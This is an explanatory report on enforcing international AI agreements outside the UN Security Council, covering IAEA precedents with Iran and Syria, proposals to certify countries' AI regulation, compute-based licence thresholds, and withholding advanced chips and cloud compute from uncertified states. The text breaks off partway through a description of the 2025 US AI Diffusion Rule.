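# Enforcing AI agreements without the Security Council by certifying countries and withholding chips

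## Why look for a way to enforce AI agreements outside the Security Council?

Governments that sign an agreement on a dangerous technology need a way to respond when one of them breaks it. For nuclear weapons, the last resort is the United Nations Security Council, a body of fifteen states that can order every UN member to stop trading with an offender. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members, and any one of them can veto such an order by voting against it.

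Some proposals for international governance of artificial intelligence (AI) do not rely on the Security Council for enforcement. An international organisation would audit how each country regulates AI and certify those that meet a common standard, and other states would restrict their AI trade with uncertified countries. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out a detailed version. The case for this approach rests largely on the Council's record of enforcement in the nuclear field.

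### The technology and its inputs

The proposals mainly target frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Trager and colleagues define these as models trained on broad data to be useful across many tasks, and capable enough to threaten public safety. Because the definition is based on what a model can do rather than its size or price, applying it takes testing and some judgement.

Developers train a model by running huge amounts of text, images or other data through it and adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs improve. Compute is the processing power needed to train and run models. Engineers often count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. Running a trained model on a task takes far less compute than training it. Trager and colleagues observe that, as a result, many firms and states that could never build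 an advanced system can still use one if they obtain the trained model.

Most of the compute for frontier AI comes from advanced AI chips, processors that carry out huge numbers of calculations in parallel and that companies install by the thousand in data centres. A developer can buy chips or rent time on someone else's over the internet. Renting this way is called cloud computing, and it lets a company in one country train a model on chips in another. Export controls are national laws that require sellers to get the government's permission before sending listed goods or technology abroad. Chips are an obvious target for these controls because they are physical objects that cross borders and, as Trager and colleagues note, their supply chains are highly concentrated.

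### Who finds, who decides and who imposes

Enforcing an agreement between states means finding that a state has broken its obligations, deciding on a response, and carrying it out, whether by refusing to sell to that state, freezing bank accounts or, at the extreme, using force. In nuclear arms control, different institutions do these jobs. This division matters for AI because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which finds whether states have broken their obligations, is one of the models that people most often suggest for an international AI agency.

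The IAEA's findings concern safeguards, its system of accounting and inspection for nuclear material. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards as a check on that promise. Under Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute, inspectors report any non-compliance to the agency's Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 member states. The Board calls on the state to fix the problem immediately. It also "shall report the non-compliance" to all IAEA members, to the Security Council (a step called a referral) and to the UN General Assembly, where every UN member has a seat.

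Despite the word "shall", the Board decides by vote, and it has sometimes found a breach and then waited months before referring it. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, counted six states that the agency had reported by then: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. Carlson adds that governments have never agreed on a definition of non-compliance. Under the standard safeguards agreement, the Board may report a state without proof that it turned nuclear material to weapons, if the agency is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion". Governments can therefore dispute even the step that looks most technical.

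The Board can impose a few penalties itself. If a state fails to correct the breach within a reasonable time, the Board can cut off nuclear assistance and call for the return of materials and equipment, and the agency can suspend the state's membership privileges. A state that has built its own programme has much less to lose from these penalties than one that relies on outside help.

Anything harsher is for the Council to decide, under Chapter VII of the United Nations Charter. Under Article 39, the Council determines whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then impose measures short of force under Article 41, including "complete or partial interruption of economic relations". If it considers those measures inadequate, it can take action by air, sea or land forces under Article 42. Every UN member agrees under Article 25 to carry out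 the Council's decisions, so sanctions or force that the Council orders ("Council measures") bind even governments that would rather stay out. The Council has no customs service or banks, so each state has to stop the shipments and freeze the accounts under its own law.

Article 27 gives each permanent member a veto over substantive decisions, which need nine of the Council's fifteen votes, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". It requires a party to a dispute to abstain only from decisions under Chapter VI, which deals with peaceful settlement, or under a related provision on regional bodies. There is no such rule for Chapter VII, which covers sanctions, so a permanent member can veto sanctions against itself.

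### Iran in 2006 and Syria in 2011

The IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance on 24 September 2005, more than two years after the Director General had reported secret nuclear activities there. It did not yet refer the case to the Security Council. The United States said the delay gave Iran another chance to choose diplomacy (Iran Watch, *U.S. Statement to the IAEA Board of Governors on Iran Resolution*, 2006). Russia and China had abstained on the finding, and Western governments spent the following months trying to win their support.

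They succeeded on 4 February 2006, when the Board voted 27 to 3, with five abstentions, to report Iran to the Council. Russia and China both voted in favour. Kerr's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* traces the change to a compromise five days earlier, under which the Council would receive the report but take no action until after the Board's next meeting, in March.

In March the Council's president issued a statement calling on Iran to take the steps that the Board required. On 31 July the Council adopted resolution 1696 by 14 votes to 1. The resolution's stated purpose, quoted in the United Nations' *Security Council Demands Iran Suspend Uranium Enrichment by 31 August* (2006), was to "make mandatory" a suspension of uranium enrichment that the IAEA had already asked for. Enrichment produces reactor fuel and, if taken further, material for bombs. Iran had a month to comply and did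 not.

On 23 December the Council unanimously imposed sanctions under Article 41, in resolution 1737. Every state had to prevent the supply of listed nuclear and missile equipment to Iran, whether from its territory, by its nationals or on ships and aircraft flying its flag. States also had to freeze the assets of people and companies the Council named, and to report within 60 days on what they had done. A new committee of Council members would follow up alleged violations and could add people and companies to the asset freeze.

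The sanctions came fifteen months after the finding, and the need for the permanent members' consent had shaped them. In the United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Sanctions on Iran for Failure to Halt Uranium Enrichment* (2006), the Russian delegate describes long and difficult consultations, rules out the use of force and asks that cooperation with Iran in other areas continue unaffected. China's delegate calls the sanctions limited and reversible. Iran still refused to halt enrichment, and the Council passed several more rounds of sanctions, which it suspended under a nuclear deal in 2015 and which came back into force in 2025.

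In September 2007 Israel destroyed a building at Dair al Zour, in Syria. In May 2011, after a three-year investigation, the IAEA concluded that the building "was very likely a nuclear reactor". Syria had never declared it. On 9 June the Board found Syria in non-compliance and referred it to the Council in a single resolution. Only about half the Board supported the resolution, which passed by 17 votes to 6 with 11 abstentions, and this time China and Russia voted against.

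Crail reports in *IAEA Sends Syria Nuclear Case to UN* that Russia argued a destroyed site "poses no threat to international peace and security". This argument directly addressed the condition in Article 39. Diplomats from abstaining countries objected instead to the evidence, saying that "very likely" was not a definite conclusion, and one of them called the legal basis fragile.

An IAEA official briefed the Council behind closed doors on 14 July. The day before, Security Council Report's *Briefing by the IAEA* (2011) expressed doubt that the briefing would lead to action, given Chinese and Russian opposition in Vienna. The newspaper Dawn reported that the Council "took no immediate action", and no sanctions over the reactor followed.

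The veto doesn't explain all of this, since China and Russia never had to use it. The evidence against Syria concerned ruins, while Iran in early 2006 was openly restarting its enrichment work. Brazil, India and South Africa, which all held Council seats in 2011, had abstained in the IAEA Board's vote on Syria, so a resolution might not have won the nine votes it needed. But the IAEA had put both states through the same procedure and made the same formal finding against each. What happened next depended on whether Russia and China were willing to act, and nothing in the IAEA's Statute could make them.

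Iran's second referral, in September 2026, met the same obstacle. The Board had found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025, the day before Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites. Reporting the breach to the Council required a separate resolution (The Express Tribune, 2026), which the Board did not pass for fifteen months. By then Iran was refusing to let inspectors into the bombed facilities. The resolution passed on 9 September by 23 votes to 3, with eight abstentions, and Russia and China voted against it. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) judges Council action unlikely for that reason, and Al-Monitor (2026) calls the referral largely symbolic.

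Eight days later the two countries did use the veto on a smaller matter, blocking a US proposal to extend the mandate of the panel of experts that monitors existing UN sanctions on Iran. Eleven members voted for the extension and two abstained, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). Russia argued that the Council's work on Iran's nuclear programme had ended in October 2025 and that the meeting had no legal basis. A permanent member can therefore weaken existing sanctions as well as block new ones.

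The General Assembly took up that veto on 1 October. A 2022 rule requires it to meet within ten working days of every veto, as Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) explains. No state has a veto in the Assembly, but on questions of peace and security the Charter lets it discuss and recommend, not order sanctions.

### The veto and AI

The leading developers of frontier AI are based in the United States and China, which both hold a veto on the Security Council. Either country could therefore block any Council measure against itself, whereas Iran and Syria had to rely on other governments to protect them there. If an AI agency modeled on the IAEA made a finding against the United States or China, it would have no effective body to refer the finding to.

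Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify countries, with enforcement left to individual states. The IAIO would judge whether a country's rules and regulator meet the agreed standard for civilian AI, which excludes systems that states build for their armies or intelligence services. Each participating state would have its own law banning imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified country, meaning one that never obtained certification or has lost it. The state could also use export controls to stop its companies from selling advanced chips to that country.

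Each legislature settles the response in advance, when it passes the law, and customs and licensing officials apply it once the certifying body has ruled. This requires no Council vote, so no permanent member can veto it. The drawback is narrower reach, since Article 25 makes Council decisions binding on every UN member, whereas a trade law binds only the people and companies under the jurisdiction of the state that passed it. A country that fails certification can go on trading with every state that has no such law, and how much it suffers depends on which markets and chip suppliers the laws cover.

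## How would an international body certify a country's AI regulation?

Each of those trade laws would depend on someone judging whether a country regulates AI well enough. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) suggested an international organisation that could do this and described several ways it could monitor countries. From least to most intrusive, these included having governments report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement, auditing national regulators, and sending inspectors to look for and enter large data centres, much as the IAEA inspects nuclear sites. They also noted that states might refuse AI imports from countries without a certificate. Trager and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the earlier paper, turned the audit option into a detailed design.

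### Standards and audits

One part of the IAIO would write the standards and another would check whether countries meet them. The standard-setters would work with national regulators, companies and academics. They would rely heavily on the companies because, as Trager and colleagues note, most of the people with the necessary expertise work for a small number of private organisations. The standard-setters would also have to work fast. Ho and colleagues warn that international standard-setting tends to be slow, while a frontier model can be outdated and widely available a year later.

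The auditors would check whether a country has written the standards into its own law and whether its regulator can reliably enforce them. Governments would supply information about their rules and how they apply them. Trager and colleagues expect the audit to look at results too, so a country with good laws could fail if it didn't enforce them. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) similarly grades countries' money-laundering controls on eleven outcomes.

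A country would keep its certificate only while it complied fully, but Trager and colleagues set out no procedure for withdrawing or restoring certification. They suggest that the governing body elect the IAIO's staff, who would run the audits, for limited terms and with quotas for each region. They don't specify how long a government would have to fix a fault or whether it could appeal. Governments at the IAEA have fought hard over when to report a breach, and a country about to lose its AI trade would have strong reason to do the same.

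### The three licences

Countries could meet the standards in different ways. In the version that Trager and colleagues sketch, national law would require three licences:

- **For models that take more than about 10^24 FLOP to train.** Before training, the developer would tell the regulator what data, methods and hardware it planned to use. The developer or an outside evaluator would assess the risks. The regulator would be able to check that training really took place on the declared hardware, and would control how the developer released and protected the model.
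- **For companies that train models above some level of compute**, which the proposal leaves open. A company would have to show good security and a record of following the rules.
- **For data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.** Operators could not rent compute to unlicensed companies or projects. They would account for the chips they bought and report customers who trained frontier models.

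The data-centre licence supports the other two, because a developer who ignored them would struggle to find enough chips in any certified country.

Under these example thresholds, someone with a data centre just below the limit of 1,000 chips would need about a month to train a model that required a licence, meaning one trained with 10^24 operations. This assumes that each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, a round figure for the best AI chips of 2023, and that training uses 40 per cent of this speed. A thousand chips would then perform 4 × 10^17 useful operations a second and reach 10^24 in 29 days.

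Lawmakers have since set higher thresholds for the models that worry them most. The figures below for existing laws come from *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026).

| Rule | Training compute | What the threshold does |
|---|---|---|
| IAIO proposal, 2023 | 10^24 FLOP | Model needs a licence |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10^25 FLOP | Law presumes "systemic risk", which the developer can contest |
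| California's Senate Bill 53, 2025 | 10^26 FLOP | Defines a "frontier model" |
| South Korea's enforcement decree, 2026 | 10^26 FLOP | One of three conditions that a model must meet together |

Schwab and colleagues also use 10^26 FLOP to decide which countries host a frontier developer. Published estimates up to July 2026 put France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere below that threshold. The 2023 proposal would require a licence at one hundredth of that amount. With the same chips as before, a thousand-chip data centre would need almost eight years to reach 10^26, while about 29,000 chips could reach it in 100 days. The data-centre licence would therefore cover any single site capable of frontier training, and many that are far too small. A developer could still split a training run between sites below the limit, which is one reason Trager and colleagues want operators to report what their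 customers do. They add that a limit on total operations per second might work better than a count of chips, and such a limit would not loosen as chips got faster.

A threshold of 10^24 FLOP may not be too low, because the compute needed for a given level of performance is falling. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that it falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, after three years a developer could match a 10^24 FLOP model with only about 3 × 10^22. An unchanged threshold would not cover the new model, even though it was as capable as one that needed a licence in 2023. Trager and colleagues accept that the threshold would have to change over time, but whether it should rise or fall depends on its purpose. A regulator should raise it to track the most capable models of the day, but lower it to keep covering models at a level of capability the regulator considers dangerous, unless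 experience shows that such models are safe enough.

### Which countries could pass an audit in 2026?

Trager and colleagues assumed that the leading AI states would soon combine licensing, or a close substitute, with legal liability for harm. Two surveys published in 2026 suggest that few countries have done so.

Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, counting the European Union as one. They looked for rules on risk assessment, testing, prohibited uses and the reporting of serious incidents. Of the 382 provisions they found, only 22 per cent were in binding law, and ten of the twenty jurisdictions had no binding provisions of their own.

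The EU comes closest to what the IAIO would want. Its AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them by trying to make them misbehave, and to report serious incidents to the European AI Office, which can investigate and fine developers. But developers do not need a licence before they start training a model.

South Korea is the only other jurisdiction in the survey whose binding duties depend on a property of the model itself. Its AI law has no channel for reporting serious incidents, and only voluntary guidelines for financial companies call for such reports. Schwab and colleagues contradict themselves on whether Korean developers must test their models. They say in their summary that they found no binding testing duty outside the EU, but in their detailed results they count Article 30 of the Korean law as one.

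An auditor would face a different problem in the United Kingdom, where the AI Security Institute has some of the most developed testing methods in the survey but no statutory mandate and no power to make a company change a model. Most other countries with a testing institute have the same gap between expertise and authority. Governments in the survey had created 31 bodies specifically for AI. Four had enforcement powers, and one of those four bodies existed only in a Kenyan bill.

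None of the relevant rules in Japan are binding, but an expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies there take ministry guidance to mean "obey". Japan might therefore pass an audit of what companies do, even though it would fail an audit of its statutes.

The second survey, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), includes the United States and China. Researchers at Renmin University, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the University of Cambridge led the work, which graded 24 countries on 22 indicators. Like an IAIO audit, the survey required more than a rule on paper where an indicator concerned implementation, so the researchers looked for records of enforcement or other action.

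More than half the countries had what the researchers call "relatively stable arrangements" for AI laws, policies and ethical rules. Only about a fifth had them for controlling deployment, an indicator that includes licensing and the power to suspend or withdraw a system. This was the countries' weakest area, and the proposed licences depend on it. The researchers relied on public documents, so they may have missed unpublished arrangements.

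The World Internet Conference lists Chinese rules on generative AI services, labels for AI-generated content, human-like chat services and AI agents. These rules govern products, whereas the IAIO's licences would begin with training. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) found that, as of October 2025, no US federal law applied to systems such as large language models. California does regulate frontier developers, so an international auditor would have to decide whether one state's law can count towards a certificate for the whole country.

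On this evidence, no country clearly meets the 2023 design in full, and neither survey covered data-centre licences. The IAIO could require all three licences, but it would then open with almost no certified members. It could instead accept the EU's system as a close substitute, which would give it enough members to function but weaken the standard.

### Why certify countries and not companies?

Some international schemes certify companies, such as the Forest Stewardship Council, whose auditors check individual timber firms. Trager and colleagues prefer to certify countries, largely to keep international inspectors away from the leading developers' secrets. Evaluating a model properly can require access to its internal numbers or to the methods used in training. They think an international body with this access would probably leak, and they note a widespread belief that some states used the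 IAEA to learn nuclear secrets. Under their plan, the national regulator examines the company and the IAIO examines the regulator, which acts as a "firewall" between the company and the IAIO.

National regulators can also respond quickly when a company breaks the rules. Certification also pressures governments not to weaken their rules to help their own companies compete.

This choice has two drawbacks. A careful company loses its markets if its government fails the audit, however good the company's own record. The firewall also makes the audit less reliable, since auditors who cannot see inside a company must largely trust the regulator's account of it. They would see the least in the countries with the most advanced developers, where a lax regulator could do the most harm.

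Secrecy also makes it harder to set the standards. If a company found a way to train models with a tenth of the compute, the IAIO should probably lower its threshold, but the company's government might not want to reveal the discovery. Trager and colleagues suggest partial remedies. Regulators can estimate how efficient training has become from models' compute use and test scores, without learning the method. The IAIO could also copy how the IAEA handled national intelligence, which it began to consider after its inspectors missed secret nuclear sites in Iraq. The IAEA limited access to a few staff, made them sign confidentiality agreements and punished leaks. As a last resort, the IAIO could consider a standard that a government recommended without explaining the technical reason. Trager and colleagues concede that other countries would find such a standard less persuasive, and that some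 governments would still withhold information.

### Help for countries without a regulator

A small country may have a large data centre but nobody who can tell how customers use it. Trager and colleagues propose that the IAIO monitor companies directly in such a country if its government asks. The IAIO's staff would do the technical work, and the government would impose any penalties. The country would save the cost of building an agency and updating its methods, and could join sooner.

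The service would partly remove the firewall, but only for governments that chose it, and few of them would have frontier developers to protect. It might also make a country's claims easier to believe. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, compared international inspection to the regular inspection of a lift, where a certificate from the building's owner would be less convincing than one from an outside inspector.

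The IAIO would, however, be certifying countries whose companies it monitored itself. Trager and colleagues think these countries might be cheaper to certify, but the auditors would also have a reason to judge their colleagues' work leniently. The most important question for certification would still be whether the government acts on the violations the IAIO reports.

### Who would run it?

Trager and colleagues leave the IAIO's legal form open. They consider a United Nations agency, an independent non-profit organisation and a partnership between governments and private groups, though their summary of the regime describes the IAIO as an independent non-profit. They doubt that a UN agency would suit AI because the Security Council's permanent members disagree more about AI than about aviation or nuclear power. ICANN, the non-profit that manages the internet's domain names, began without a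 treaty and works well, but many governments complain that they have too little say in it.

Countries might agree to a treaty. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to the World Internet Conference. Trager and colleagues also suggest that a small group of countries could start the IAIO and admit others later. A small group would find it easier to agree and to share sensitive information, but countries that had no part in writing the standards might resist them.

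Under the proposal, the IAIO's board would preferably include states with and without frontier developers, technical experts and civil society groups. It could reserve seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries and review the list over time, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. Weighted votes or decisions by consensus could also give powerful states more influence. The United States and China may not join without some arrangement of this kind. But if the board decided on certificates by consensus, either country could block the loss of its own certificate, which would recreate the veto that the IAIO was designed to avoid.

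### Military and intelligence AI

Trager and colleagues give practical reasons for leaving military and intelligence AI out of the IAIO's remit. Private companies do most frontier development. In 2022, US firms invested about $47 billion in AI and the US government about $3 billion. Military agreements also take longer to negotiate, and Trager and colleagues do not want them to delay civilian rules. They hope that methods tested on civilian AI will later help to control military systems.

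The exclusion would let a government avoid oversight by taking over a civilian project and declaring it military. South Korea's AI law, for example, exempts AI used only for defence or national security, and the government sets the scope of that exemption by presidential decree. If other countries did the same, the IAIO would need its own rule for deciding when a project stops being civilian.

### An invented example

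Imagine a country called Selvia, with one data centre of 5,000 advanced chips and a few small AI companies. Its parliament passes a law creating all three licences, and the government applies for certification. The auditors approve the law but find that the new regulator has four employees, none of whom can verify where a model was trained. Selvia asks the IAIO to monitor its companies and gives a ministry the power to fine them. The auditors return, see that the arrangement works, and grant the certificate. Selvian companies can now sell AI products in countries that require certification, and Selvia becomes eligible to buy advanced chips from participating states, although exporters may still refuse for other reasons.

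Three years later, the data centre's owner rents 2,000 chips to an unlicensed company for 90 days. On the assumptions used earlier, this is enough for about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, six times the threshold for a model licence. IAIO monitors spot the training run and tell the ministry, which does nothing because the owner has friends in government.

The rest of this example goes beyond the 2023 proposal. Suppose the IAIO publishes a warning and gives Selvia six months to act. Selvia still has the required law, so the audit depends on whether the government will enforce it. The government issues no fine by the deadline, so the IAIO withdraws the certificate.

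Countries with import laws now block products whose supply chains include Selvian AI, including products from companies that followed every rule. Countries with matching export laws stop sales of advanced chips to Selvia. If the IAIO has made enforcement a condition of certification, every other certified country must apply both measures or risk losing its own certificate. These measures don't affect a model that the Selvian army is training on its own chips. To recover its certificate, Selvia would presumably have to punish the data centre's owner, bring the unlicensed company under control and pass another audit.

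## How would chips and cloud computing be withheld from uncertified countries?

Losing the right to buy advanced chips hurts a country like Selvia only if it can't get them elsewhere. AI chips suit this kind of pressure because so few companies can make them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares them with nuclear technology. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of states that coordinate their nuclear exports, controls goods that each have 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three.

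### From chip design to data centre

An AI chip starts as a design. The American company Nvidia designs the best-selling AI chips, and its main competitors outside China are also American. Their engineers arrange billions of transistors, the microscopic switches that do the arithmetic, using software mostly from two other American companies, Synopsys and Cadence.

A factory then prints the design onto silicon wafers with lithography machines, which use light to project the circuit pattern. The smallest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that sells machines that use it. The Dutch government controls their export and has kept them out of China. The machines contain German mirrors and American light sources. Factories also need machines to deposit, etch and inspect thin layers of material, and most of these machines come from the United States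 and Japan.

Nvidia has no chip factories and relies on TSMC, a Taiwanese company, to make its chips. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) put TSMC's share of advanced AI chips at 90 per cent and named Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States as TSMC's only major competitors. TSMC has since started making AI chips in Arizona as well.

AI chips use stacks of memory chips, called high-bandwidth memory, mounted beside the processor to feed it data fast enough. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron make nearly all of this memory. TSMC packages much of it together with the processors, and in some years a shortage of packaging capacity has limited how many AI chips Nvidia could ship.

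Finally, data-centre operators install the chips and use them or rent them out. O'Keefe lists Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta, all American, as the largest providers of the compute that frontier training needs. He estimates that the United States and its democratic allies in Asia and Europe contribute more than 90 per cent of the value of the whole supply chain.

A government's leverage depends more on whether anyone can replace its companies than on its share of that value. The Netherlands earns a modest part of the total, but no factory can make the most advanced chips in quantity without machines from the Dutch company ASML. US law also covers many chips that never enter the United States. The Commerce Department claims authority over foreign-made chips if the factory uses American software or equipment, as practically every advanced factory does.

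Withholding cloud computing works fastest, because a cloud company can close a customer's account the same day. If Nvidia stops delivering chips, the customer keeps the ones it has but falls behind as its competitors buy newer ones. Refusing to sell lithography machines takes years to have an effect, but it makes it harder for a country to produce its own replacements for the chips it can no longer buy.

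The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan could stop most of the world's supply of advanced chips if they acted together. Taiwan's participation would raise a diplomatic problem because Taiwan isn't a member of the United Nations, and the UN's aviation agency doesn't admit it. An IAIO inside the UN system would probably have to exclude Taiwan, where most AI chips are made. An independent organisation could admit Taiwan but might then struggle to recruit China.

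### The IAIO's export rule

Under the IAIO proposal, each participating state would add certification to its conditions for exporting "AI inputs, models, and products". Trager and colleagues expect certification to be necessary for a sale but not sufficient, because governments already consider other things when they license AI exports. The United States, for example, restricts chip sales to China largely because it fears they would help the Chinese military, and it could keep those restrictions even if China were certified.

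This makes the certificate worth more to some countries than to others. A small country that no supplier regards as a rival could expect to buy chips once it passed the audit. China would have to open its regulator to foreign auditors without knowing whether it would get any chips in return.

Trager and colleagues suggest that the exporting states could coordinate as they already do in four supplier groups, which cover missiles, nuclear technology, chemical and biological materials, and conventional arms. Members tell each other which exports worry them and how they decide on licences. The groups also have experience with ordinary goods that have dangerous uses, such as industrial chemicals and laboratory equipment, so they are a reasonable template for controlling chips that can run a weather forecast or train a frontier model.

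Some of these groups have a "no undercut" policy, which keeps a buyer refused by one member from simply going to another. In the Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological goods, a member that refuses an export licence notifies the others, which have agreed not to approve essentially the same sale without consulting it first. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and related technology, has a weaker rule. A member can approve a sale that another has refused, and for some goods it only has to report this afterwards. Neither group has legal power over its members.

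If every supplier's law required a certificate, none could sell to an uncertified country, and the no-undercut policy would add little. It would matter more when a supplier refused a *certified* country for reasons of its own. Suppose the United States rejected an order from China, which was certified, and South Korea was willing to fill it. Under a strict policy, South Korea would have to consult the United States first, so a US objection could obstruct China's purchases from other suppliers even though China had passed its audit. The IAIO's members would have to decide whether the policy covered such cases.

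Exporters also need to know where their chips end up, since a company in a certified country could resell them to a buyer in an uncertified one. Trager and colleagues suggest the IAIO could track the location and ownership of AI hardware, much as the IAEA helps track nuclear material. They recommend exploring a registry in which every chip has a unique identity number.

The proposal's section on exports doesn't mention rented compute, but the data-centre licence would cover some of it, since operators could not serve unlicensed customers. A Selvian company would presumably need a licence from the data centre's host country to train a large model there, and that country's regulator could refuse. Companies could still rent compute for jobs too small to need a licence.

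Under the export rule, a country would keep the chips it already had. When Selvia lost its certificate, it still had a data centre with 5,000 chips. On the assumptions used earlier, these could reach the licence threshold of 10^24 FLOP in less than six days. Selvia's companies would find it hard to expand or to match the newest foreign models, but the data centre that caused the dispute could keep operating.

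### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield proposes a narrower bargain, in which an International AI Agency would certify countries' rules for frontier AI and a Secure Chips Agreement would bar uncertified countries from importing state-of-the-art chips. The agency would also promote research and help members share the benefits of AI, so that joining would bring more than inspections.

The agreement borrows from Article III of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows a party to supply nuclear material or specialised equipment to a state without nuclear weapons only if IAEA safeguards apply to the material involved. Because the duty falls on the seller, a buyer that refuses safeguards loses its lawful suppliers without any finding by the IAEA Board or vote in the Security Council.

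Article III requires safeguards only on what a supplier sells, so for two decades a state outside the treaty could import a reactor under safeguards and run a secret programme elsewhere. In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed to sell only to states that accepted safeguards on all their nuclear material. Belfield's agreement would start from something like this stricter condition, since the agency would judge a country's whole system of regulation rather than one data centre.

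The suppliers have also made exceptions. In 2008 they exempted India from the 1992 condition, although India had nuclear weapons and had never joined the treaty. The United States wanted closer relations with India and had lobbied for the exemption. Chip suppliers might also exempt an uncertified country they wanted as an ally.

Belfield's proposal also depends on chips being hard to stockpile. Unlike uranium, which can be stored for centuries, AI chips lose much of their value within a few years as faster ones appear. Belfield projects that, if past growth continues, the largest training runs could use 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030. A country that had stored 100,000 of the best chips of 2023 could perform about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, less than 1/500 of what such a run could use.

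This argument works better for keeping a country away from the frontier than for keeping it below a fixed level of danger. Old chips can still run trained models, and they can train better ones as training becomes more efficient. Belfield acknowledges that his proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly or if developers learned to spread training across many sites.

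He would introduce the agreement in stages:

- Chips get unique identity numbers and a registry.
- Sellers and buyers document each transfer, and auditors make random checks.
- Manufacturers build security features into the chips themselves.
- The agreement supports the agency's safeguards and monitoring.

Suppliers would thus learn to track chips before they relied on withholding them. Belfield expects the institutions he describes to take years or decades to build.

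### Chips for Peace

Under O'Keefe's plan, named after President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, members would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits with other members, and stopping countries outside the group from obtaining high-risk systems. The United States and its democratic allies would form the core of the group because they can exclude others from the hardware supply chain.

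O'Keefe would begin with export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. The controls could then extend to large amounts of cloud computing, since a company that can't buy chips may be able to rent them, and to the weights of dangerous models (the internal numbers that training produces). Outsiders could still use high-risk models on conditions that the members set together. O'Keefe compares the early version of the group to COCOM, the committee through which Western states coordinated controls on technology for the Soviet bloc during the Cold War.

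A central organisation would publish standards, and each country would write them into law. Inspectors from the organisation and experts from other member states would check compliance, and powerful members would contribute intelligence. O'Keefe thinks a country that broke the rules should risk expulsion, which would cut it off from frontier hardware and software.

Benefit-sharing is meant to make the rules worth accepting for countries without frontier companies. The benefits could be cheap access to advanced models, help adapting them to local needs, computing capacity reserved for running them, training for local staff, or cash. O'Keefe wants recipient countries to help design these benefits. He notes that some people in poorer countries think the IAEA's equivalent programmes have fallen short, and that China may offer technology on easier terms.

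How well expulsion would work depends on the form of the benefits. O'Keefe worries that a country could collect chips and model weights and then leave the agreement with them. Subsidised access to a model in another country's data centre would avoid this problem, because the host could cut off access at once. But it would also leave the recipient permanently dependent on the host, and many governments are building their own data centres to escape that kind of dependence.

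O'Keefe thinks Chips for Peace works best if private companies do most frontier development and governments regulate them in good faith. He doubts that states would police their own AI projects as strictly, and suspects they might be lenient with favoured companies. He also points out that AI chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium, so withholding them does more harm to hospitals, universities and ordinary businesses.

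### The 2025 draft agreement

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose halting the most advanced AI development until it is safe, possibly for decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that thinks superintelligence (AI much more capable than people at every mental task) is likely to cause human extinction. Their draft agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, the level at which the IAIO proposal would require a licence. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring.

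The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its Executive Council. Countries outside the coalition would face export controls on chips and the inputs for making them. The coalition could add the usual international pressure, such as economic sanctions and visa bans. It would also "disrupt ASI development if needed" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). Countries that joined could receive security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

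Scher and colleagues treat outsiders this severely because they think a halt fails if anyone continues. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by the United States and China without global enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. An IAIO could work without some countries, but this agreement could not work if even one outsider had a serious programme.

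For the same reason, the draft covers chips that companies already have. The coalition would look for them using purchase records, electricity consumption, intelligence and inspections. It would also ban keeping more than 16 chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100, a leading model of 2023, together outside monitored facilities. On the earlier assumptions, a cluster of 16 such chips would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations.

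Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist. If it did, the United States and China would no longer veto its enforcement against themselves, and the Security Council might be able to act.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The United States briefly adopted a system of its own for deciding which countries could buy AI chips. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided the world into three groups:

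- **Eighteen close allies**, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could buy chips almost freely.
- **China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes** remained largely shut out.
- **Everyone else**, including India, Israel and Poland, faced limits. The default allowance for a country was equivalent to about 50,000 H100 chips from 2025 to 2027.

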